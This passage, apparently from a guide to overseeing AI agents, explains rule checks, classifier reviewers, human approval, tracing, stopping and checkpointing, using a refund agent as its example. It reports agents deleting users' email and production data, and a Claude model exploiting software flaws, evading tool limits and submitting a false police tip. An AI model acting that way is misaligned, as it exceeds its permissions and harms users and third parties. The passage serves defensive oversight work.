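The explanation an agent receives for a refusal also affects task success. With LeanGuard, success fell to 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run, compared with 70.9% when it was told which rule it had violated and given a hint. Even with the hint, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9% of cases. Some of the remaining actions should never have gone ahead, but agents can also get stuck, as in one airline task where the agent kept proposing the forbidden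 change and failed all five attempts.

Rules that check a tool call's arguments let agents do more useful work than rules that block whole tools. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that can allow a sensitive tool within narrow limits. An agent using this system completed nearly as many tasks as an unrestricted agent, and did better on long tasks than one restricted to a simple list of permitted tools.

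Checking a rule takes very little time. AgentSpec took one to three milliseconds per check, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Writing rules during a run is slower. Progent and Sapien both generate a policy for each new task. In Sapien, that step causes almost all the added delay and can take up most of a short run.

Progent uses a model to draft its rules and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision would permit any call that the old rules blocked. If it wouldn't, the revision takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of revisions did in one test. This approach suits a general assistant, whose tasks are hard to predict. The refund agent does the same job every day, so the shop can write its rules once, test them on past cases and avoid the delay.

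## Checks by classifier models and approval by people

Fixed rules can't tell whether a customer who writes "just forget the whole order" wants to cancel or has given up complaining. Operators leave such questions of meaning to a second model or a person.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. A permission pattern can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect file contents.

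Deletions raise the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. A rule that allows or forbids deleting branches can't determine which branches the user meant.

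### What a checker receives and returns

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a separate model call that judges one proposed action at a time:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse.
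2. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Its first pass returns only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the first pass flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

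The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. If it received the explanations, an agent might persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". In Anthropic's tests, including the extra material made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

In OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, by contrast, the reviewing model also receives tool output and the agent's visible updates, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can look things up but can't change anything. It reviews only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox or otherwise require approval, and it returns a decision with a reason.

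A check before the tool call can prevent harm directly, but Claude Code also has checks at other points. One scans incoming material, such as web pages, for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it. Another reviews the work of a subagent, a second agent that the main agent has given part of the task. When the subagent finishes, the check can warn the main agent about the subagent's actions but can't reverse them.

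### Why most flagged actions are harmless

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A checker catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of its 109 flags, or 8%, are correct. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of those that the checker catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

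share of flags that are correct = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, false alarms outnumber correct flags even if f is low. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode and to a checker that reviews fewer actions. The ten harmful actions are still hypothetical.

| Checker | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
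| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Auto mode, first pass only | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both passes | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms, reviewing only 720 actions | 9 | 7 | 56% |

The last row covers the case where fixed rules and a sandbox have already dealt with 9,280 harmless actions. The number comes from an example in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Filtering out harmless actions before they reach the checker can therefore help more than improving the checker.

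A false alarm does less harm if the agent can try another way, because most false alarms then lead only to a retry. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half of the times it was denied. If every block ended the run, the operator in the first row would lose about 100 pieces of legitimate work to stop nine harmful actions.

A person who has to review all 109 flagged actions soon learns to expect a harmless request, because about 92% of them are fine. If the reviewer stops only half of the nine harmful actions, the classifier and reviewer together catch 45% of harmful actions instead of 90%.

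### Error rates of published checkers

At launch, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. A refund checker could make the same mistake by treating a supervisor's message, "sort out the Martin case", as approval for a $380 refund proposed by the agent.

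Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour and approved 99.1% of real requests. Some of the denials of real requests may have been correct, so the remaining 0.9% isn't necessarily the false-alarm rate.

A checker built for another purpose can do much worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's 2024 classifier for detecting harmful text. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations with 9% false alarms, but only 54% of the planted instructions in a test of agents that use tools, with 10% false alarms. The shop should test any checker on its own past refunds, including some that staff later judged wrong.

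Having people review only the cases where the checker is unsure can miss most of its mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

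### When the checker has the same gap as the agent

If an employee has already refunded the coffee machine in a billing system that the agent can't query, a second model given the same order record won't find that refund either, so it may approve the second refund that the agent proposes.

In 44 of the 95 unsuccessful runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent checked something and wrongly accepted it. Some of these checkers reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs. Others confirmed a fact that another agent had made up, or verified an answer to the wrong question because the task had been garbled before it reached them.

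Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool output, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or invented it. When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction appears in the subagent's run where a user's message would, so the task can look authorised to the classifier even if no user asked for it. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over.

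Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists missing context about the user's environment as one reason the classifier may allow a risky action. Adding such context seems to help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly after it began receiving facts such as whether a code repository was public. Those tests used deliberate attacks, so the gain could differ for honest mistakes.

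Using a different model as the checker helps with some errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in documents and code written by a Claude model. One review by the Claude model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

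It's also unclear how much different models' mistakes overlap. Song cites a study in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models mostly erred on different cases, with an average overlap of 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming. These results are compatible, because models may seldom err on the same case but often give the same wrong answer when they do. Using different models doesn't help when a refund record is missing, because none of them can supply it.

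A checker needs its own access to the facts. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a check for programming agents that extracts the assumptions behind a proposed command (for example, that a file exists) and tests them in the real environment. The check skips any assumption whose details it can't work out before the command runs. The shop's harness could similarly give the checker a fresh list of refunds from every payment system. It should also give the checker staff members' original messages from storage, so that the checker still sees any instruction lost in compaction.

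### What an approval request must show

People who approve an agent's actions can lack context too. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80, an action went through because the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains.

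*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the wording of a request matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

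The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval request. Each person judged six acceptable actions and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
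| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last improvement is uncertain. With only 20 people per version, the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to four points more. Half of the requests were bad, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see.

For the $140 refund, the approval request should quote the shop's rule and show the exact call, taken from the harness rather than from the agent's description. It should then state the result: "This pays $140 to the customer's card and would be the first refund on this order." If the customer sent no photograph of the damage, it should say so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also proposes showing whether the user could recover from the action.

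A statement of consequences can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software, which traces where each file's contents came from, identified 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Reviewers therefore need access to the records behind the statement.

### Recording consent

Consent that exists only as a sentence in a conversation is hard to check. A supervisor may write "yes, go ahead" after the agent has mentioned three refunds. The harness can instead save a structured record when the supervisor presses the approval button:

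```
decision:    approved
decided_by:  supervisor_3
call:        issue_refund(order 5531, 140.00, USD)
valid:       one use, until 17:00 today
```

Before the payment, the harness compares the call with the record and blocks the call if the order or amount has changed. The agent must not be able to write or edit these records.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to settle complaints. The company that provides an agent deposits money to back specific promises, such as that the agent will take no destructive action without permission. The harness records each tool call and permission decision. If a user complains, an independent program checks whether a matching approval came before the call, and the user receives a payment if the agent broke the promise.

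On three benchmarks, the program detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the harnesses to save more structured information, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. The whole gain came from the customer-service benchmark, where detection rose from 18% to 60%, largely because the harness now recorded the customer's approval of each exact call. Three language models labeled the violations in that benchmark, and their majority vote matched human judgment on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

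A consent record can show that someone approved an exact shell command, but not what the command did. Hua and colleagues cite a case in which a subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and ran a delete command on the user's home directory. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, a record could have exposed every unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated tool, but only the unapproved commands if it had used a shell. Actions that need approval should therefore have their own tools, with the target and amount as separate arguments.

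### When nobody answers

The supervisor may have gone home when the request arrives, and the harness should not treat a missing reply as approval. It can hold the refund, pass the request to a second person after an hour, and cancel it at the end of the next working day. If approval comes late, the harness has to check whether the order has changed.

The agent must also distinguish a timeout from a refusal, or it may tell the customer that the shop has rejected the claim. When its reviewing model takes too long, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. If no user is present to ask, Claude Code ends a run that has reached its limit of blocked actions.

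### How frequent requests weaken attention

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering account, and 97% according to its August figures. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object to larger decisions.

Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers as they worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

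Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Still, an inattentive person adds almost nothing to a model check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Asking people to review fewer actions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which were unauthorised because they went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action allowed 40% of the unauthorised ones. In another group, a model approved the routine actions and left people to review ten, including all seven unauthorised ones, yet they allowed 46% of the seven. A third group wrote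 their own rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions that reached them.

Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems helpful even though nobody had requested it. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, which weakens the comparison. Still, the study suggests that people often judge whether an action seems useful rather than whether they authorised it, so an approval request should show the original task.

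Companies have begun removing people from routine approvals. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant approval requests and a model reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

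### Choosing between automatic action, a model check and a person

A practical rule is to choose the check according to how much harm a wrong action could do and whether anyone could undo it:

| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can undo it | Run automatically | Model check |
| Nobody can reliably undo it | Model check | Model check, then a person's approval |

Fixed rules still apply in every cell. The refund agent can save a delivery preference automatically. A model should check a $30 refund, which is small but hard to recover. It should also check a change to hundreds of customer records, which the shop could restore from a backup. A $140 refund should need a person's approval. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when auto mode is available.

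The shop can estimate the limit between small and large refunds. Suppose each human review costs $2 in staff time, 4% of the refunds that reach a reviewer are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those. A review then saves an average of 2% of the refund, so it pays for itself on refunds above $100. If tired reviewers caught only 13.6% of the errors, as in Anthropic's test, the limit would have to rise to about $370.

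The harm should include everything that one decision causes. Deleting one email may be trivial, but a command that deletes five hundred counts as large harm, and so does a loop that deletes them one at a time.

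## Recording and monitoring what agents do

A $40 refund is below the shop's $100 limit, so no person reviews it, and a model check will sometimes approve a wrong one. If the cause remains, such as a false note in memory, the agent will make the same mistake with the next customer. A simple formula estimates the loss:

damage = rate of bad actions × (time to detect + time to stop) × harm per action

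If the agent issues one wrong $40 refund a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice and 10 to stop it, the loss is 1 × (30 + 10) × $40 = $1,600. Halving the detection time would save $600, while halving the stopping time would save $200.

The formula assumes a steady stream of similar mistakes. It doesn't fit a single command that erases a database in seconds, because the harm is complete before anyone can respond. In that case, monitoring helps only if staff notice the loss while they can still recover the data.

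### What a trace records

The harness should write the trace, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In the coffee machine case, the entry for the step that issued the $140 refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What staff can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 20817, step 3, 14:02:11 | The order of events |
| Versions | Model, harness and tool versions | Whether the trouble began with an update |
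| Instructions in context | Operator's rules, version 14, including the $100 limit | Whether the model lacked a rule or ignored it |
| Memory in context | Note 56, version 2: "prefers store credit" | Which other runs used the same note |
| Other input | Email 881; order 5531 as read at 14:02:09 | Whether the model had stale facts |
| Proposed call | `issue_refund(5531, 140.00, USD)` | What the model chose to do |
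| Checks | Rule "ask above $100" applied; supervisor_3 approved at 14:20 | Which controls acted, and how |
| Result | Payment service confirmed refund 7719 at 14:20:03 | What actually happened |
| Usage | 4,200 tokens in, 85 out, $0.014 | Cost |

The harness assembles the context, so it can list the contents at every step. The list for step 1 of this run would show the same rules and email but no order record, because the agent hadn't looked it up yet. In a longer run, the list also changes at each compaction. If a supervisor's instruction appears in the list at step 40 but not at step 41, staff can tell when the agent lost it. This works only if the harness stores each instruction as a separate item. Otherwise staff have to read the full input for both steps.

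The harness should record each tool call before sending it and add the result afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the entry will have no result. If the call was for a refund, for example, staff will then know to check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

Full inputs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop could keep that text for a month under restricted access and keep the identifiers for longer. Once the text is deleted, though, nobody can rerun the case exactly as it happened.

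### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one timed operation and able to contain other spans. Its conventions for generative AI define separate kinds of span for agent runs, model calls and tool calls. They also give standard names to fields such as the model, tool, conversation and token count, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same trace.

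By default, the conventions leave out message text, system instructions and tool arguments, which can be long and contain personal data. A developer has to turn on recording for them. At the end of 2025, the project still classed the conventions as in development, so field names could change between releases. The conventions also had no standard field for a memory note's version or for the refund rule that a call had triggered. The shop can add its own fields for these, but it has to set up its monitoring product to use them.

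### Signals during a run

Monitoring software can compute several warning signs from the trace while the agent works:

| Signal | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Count calls among the last ten with the same tool, arguments and result | Loops in which the agent varies its wording |
| No progress | Count steps since the last milestone, such as finding the order or confirming the refund | Steady progress on the wrong order |
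| Rising errors | Compare the share of failed calls among the last 20 with the usual share | Wrong calls that succeed |
| Refused actions | Divide the calls that rules, checkers or people refused by all proposed calls | Harmful actions that no rule covers |
| Cost per step | Multiply tokens by their price, add tool fees and compare with the median for similar steps | Cheap mistakes, including most wrong refunds |
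| Sampled grading | Have a model grade a random share of finished runs | Runs outside the sample and runs the model misjudges |

To count repeated calls, the software should first strip out timestamps and request numbers, or no two calls will match. It should also compare the calls' results, since an agent that checks a delivery and gets a new status each time isn't stuck. A progress alarm would have gone off early in the 81 turns that one agent spent waiting for "Alex Turner". It would probably have missed the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, unless the software checked each milestone against the real project folder.

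Alarm thresholds should be based on ordinary runs. If 4% of tool calls normally fail and failures are independent, five or more failures in a group of 20 calls would occur by chance about once in a thousand groups. But agents' mistakes cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on programming, command-line and biology tasks. In the command-line runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. An error alarm will therefore go off more often than the simple calculation predicts, but many of the extra alarms will point to runs with real problems.

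A rise in refused actions is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lost a rule or the shop may have added one that blocks legitimate refunds. Staff need to read some of the refused calls to find out which happened.

The simple alarms miss many failures. In about 84% of the failed programming and command-line runs, the last step looked correct. Even a successful run can do damage. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

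Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their safety audit, three-quarters of them irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. A model that reads the whole run can catch more, but only if its judgments are reliable.

### How much a sample of graded runs can catch

Suppose a model grades a share s of all runs and recognises a share r of the bad ones it reads. On average, the number of bad runs up to and including the first one it catches is

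1 / (s × r)

In the tests on programming runs, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed runs and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 32%. If a model graded 5% of the shop's runs, one as sensitive as GPT-5.5 would catch the problem after an average of 24 bad runs, and one as sensitive as Opus 4.6 after 63. At one wrong refund a minute, with immediate grading and ten minutes to stop the agent, the expected loss would be about $1,400 with the more sensitive model and $2,900 with the other. At one wrong refund a day, even the more sensitive model would take over three weeks on average to catch the problem.

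GPT-5.5 was sensitive, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. If 2% of the shop's runs were bad, such a grader would flag 55% of all runs. If that share rose to 10%, it would flag 58%, a change that staff could easily overlook.

A refund case is shorter and simpler than most of those programming runs, so a grader should do better on it. On the much shorter biology runs, Opus 4.6 flagged 58% of the failed runs and none of the correct ones, though there were only 102 runs in total. The shop can also ask the grader a narrower question, such as whether the refunded amount matches the evidence in the case. Staff should grade some of the same runs themselves, including some that the model passed, to measure how often it is wrong.

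The sampling rate can vary by type of run. The shop could grade every run that issued a refund and only a small share of those that answered delivery questions, since mistakes with refunds cost more.

### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows how long an unwanted action can stay hidden, even at the company that built the model. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool.

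Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved killing. It used the Philadelphia police's tip form to report having seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

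ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police say they learned of it nine days after that, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". The police department's system had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it.

Claude's instructions, as quoted by ABC News, ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A count of refused actions would therefore probably have missed the tip, and so would an error alarm if the form accepted the submission normally. If the refund agent issued one wrong $40 refund a day, the same 72-day delay would cost $2,880, more than the one-a-minute fault that staff stopped after 40 minutes.

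Reviewers can miss an incident even when it has been recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company used an agent to select about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and a scan of these found three incidents. The selection had missed another set of transcripts that involved internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

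Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Filtering first makes a search of this size practical, but the review can't catch incidents in transcripts the filter leaves out. If the harness records every outside connection in a dedicated field, staff can find the relevant runs with a query instead of inferring internet access from the text.

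### Stopping an agent from outside

A stop message in the conversation is only more input for the model. The harness delivers it at the next model call, so any tool call already under way continues. The model may overlook the message, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did when it went on deleting her email. If the main agent has handed work to subagents, they may never receive the message.

A dependable stop mechanism acts on the harness or the agent's credentials. The harness can check a switch before every tool call, and the model must be unable to change that switch. Staff should also be able to revoke the agent's payment token in case the harness freezes.

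Software can also stop an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The time to stop is close to zero for the attempts it recognises.

Stopping the refund agent leaves work half done, and the harness has to deal with it in order:

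1. Block new tool calls by the agent and its subagents. Stop the queue, scheduled jobs and automatic retries from starting more work.
2. Cancel every call that the harness hasn't sent, including refunds awaiting approval. Otherwise a supervisor's late reply could release one of them.
3. Ask the payment service about each refund that the harness sent but never saw confirmed. A missing reply doesn't mean the payment failed, and sending it again could pay the customer twice.
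4. Give staff a list of unfinished cases, such as customers who have received a refund but no email.
5. Save the trace, the context and the relevant memory before anyone restarts the agent.

Killing the agent's process immediately is the right response to a running deletion, since more data may be lost every second. For a payment, it is usually better to let the current call finish and block the next one, because killing the process could leave the shop unsure whether the payment went through.

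Staff can also stop only part of the agent's work. If they disable the refund tool, the agent can still answer questions about deliveries. A false alarm then disrupts less work, so the shop can set the alarm to go off sooner. Staff should practise both kinds of stop and time them, because the ten minutes in the damage estimate is otherwise a guess.

Someone also has to find and remove the cause before the agent resumes. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents sometimes noticed trouble but never completely removed the faulty state. An agent restarted with the same false note will probably repeat the refunds.

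### Finding the step that caused the failure

The final wrong action is often easy to find, but the mistake that led to it may be many steps earlier. In 2025, researchers ran the first large-scale test of how well models can locate that mistake, using the Who&When collection of failed multi-agent runs. The best method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

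Rahman and colleagues built a harder test from runs of up to 200 steps. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Six models then tried to find the same step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the failed programming runs, finding the step in 26.8% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7.2%. GPT-5.5 did best on command-line tasks, at 32.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the runs and the definition of the target step differ.

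The models often picked a step close to the first mistake. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 48.7% of the programming runs. An investigator can therefore use a model to choose which part of a trace to read first, but should check its answer.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on about 1,900 runs with every step labelled correct or wrong, and it did better than larger general models. Most steps in these runs are correct, so a poor scoring rule would reward a model for approving everything. The researchers multiplied the share of correct steps the model approved by the share of wrong steps it caught, so a model that approved everything earned 1 × 0 = 0 for its step labels on a failed run. Averaging the two shares would have given it (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

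Scout located failures more accurately than the frontier models on runs it had not seen in training. It also raised agents' success rates by choosing the best of several attempts at the same task, from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The refund agent can't use Scout this way on live payments, because every attempt could move money. It could instead draft several decisions and have a verifier choose one before it calls any tool.

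In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators could not identify a decisive first mistake, usually because several weak decisions had added up. People can also mean different things by the responsible step. Wang and colleagues annotated 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of them they traced the fault to a point before the step that the collection's human annotators had marked as decisive. Both answers can be useful. For the $500 note, one might identify the saved claim and the other the missing check before the payment.

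### Replaying incidents as tests

Once staff suspect a cause, they can recreate the incident in a test system and see whether removing that cause prevents the harm. They can then keep the recreated incident as a regression test and rerun it after every change to check that the failure hasn't returned.

The simplest replay feeds the recorded tool calls to the harness again. It takes little compute and gives the same result each time, so it works well for checking whether a new refund rule would have blocked the payment. But it can't show what a new model would do, because no model makes any decisions during the replay. To test that, staff have to give the new model the same situation, replace the real services with simulated ones and let it choose many times.

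Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for publicly reported incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses agents to collect reports, check them against the most detailed source available and rebuild them offline. Each rebuilt incident comes with a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

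effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

For the Replit incident, the researchers asked agents to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the live production database. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation. Ordinary code checked the database for harm, so the results didn't depend on agents' claims of success.

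ROGUE-AI built 108 replications of 96 incidents at an average cost of $3.28 each, and 89% of them reproduced the reported harm. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Rerunning the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Many incident reports leave out details such as the original model or its instructions, so the researchers filled these gaps with neutral defaults. A replication can therefore show that a hazard causes harm in similar circumstances, but not that it caused the original incident.

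A company with full traces has to guess less when it reconstructs a failure. The shop could rebuild the $380 refund with a simulated payment service, run it 30 times with the $500 note in memory and 30 times without, and count the unapproved payments. It should run the whole test with the harness's refund limit off, to test the model, and again with it on, to test the limit. It needs many runs because the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20% after 15 harmless sessions, and 11% after 30.

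Replays can also test a proposed fix. After each tool output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. Writing the warning requires knowing the hazard, which is much easier after an incident.

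Replays cover only failures that someone has already found. Bot Mutiny reports that after the police tip and the other cases, Anthropic built tools that blocked all of the described actions in tests. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

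## Saving and restoring an agent's own state

Stopping an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made to its own state. The refund agent may still have the wrong customer number in its context, a false note half-written to memory and a changed file. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state, lets the harness return the agent to a point before the mistake or continue a run after a crash. This works only if the checkpoint includes everything the agent's next steps depend on.

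### What a checkpoint has to hold

If a checkpoint is incomplete, a crash erases any state the harness didn't save. Any state the harness doesn't restore during a deliberate rollback stays as the failed attempt left it.

| Part of the state | If a crash loses it | If a rollback leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent has no record of the request or its earlier results | The agent keeps working from the failed attempt's conclusions |
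| Plan and progress | It repeats finished steps | It skips steps that the rollback has undone |
| Files | Its earlier work is missing | Bad edits remain |
| Running processes | A server that the task needs has stopped | A program still holds data from files that no longer exist |
| Unfinished memory writes | A useful note never reaches the store | A false note comes back in a later session |
| State on the model server | The next reply takes longer | The model may still act on deleted text |

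Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much the first four parts matter. For each of three agents they took 100 tasks that the agent had solved, replayed the recorded runs and caused one crash at a random point in each. They then counted the runs that still ended correctly:

| What the harness restored | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, bug fixes |
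|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files was enough for the bug fixes because only the final code counted, but the command-line tasks often depended on a program running in the background. In a smaller test with a live model instead of a recording, restoring only the conversation worked in 28% of cases, compared with 6% in replay, because the agent could sometimes repair the damage. Restoring both the conversation and the files worked in 34% of cases, compared with 48% in replay. Some agents noticed that something was missing and made further changes that took them off course.

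The last row of the first table is the easiest to overlook. A model server often stores its intermediate calculations in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. If the harness deletes part of the conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model still has access to the deleted part.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with seven open models and nine variations of a task in which the model had to send a document. The application had discarded a branch of the conversation that named the wrong recipient. With the old cache, the model sent the document to that recipient in 25 of the 63 cases, although no final request contained the name. Two models did so every time and three never did. Rebuilding the cache from the retained conversation corrected all 25 cases.

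This problem affects servers that keep a cache for a whole session, but not those whose cache reuses calculations only for text present in the current request. When a commercial provider doesn't reveal what it keeps, Shah and Kathrotia recommend resending the full conversation without any saved server state.

Most products save only part of this list. According to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save messages, results and progress through the workflow, but not the files an agent has changed. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files, and Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. The sandbox service E2B saves all of a sandbox's files and running processes. Across these five designs, the paper found that a harness can restore a checkpoint faithfully and still resume a run whose state, assumptions and external effects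 never existed together in any valid history.

### A restore, step by step

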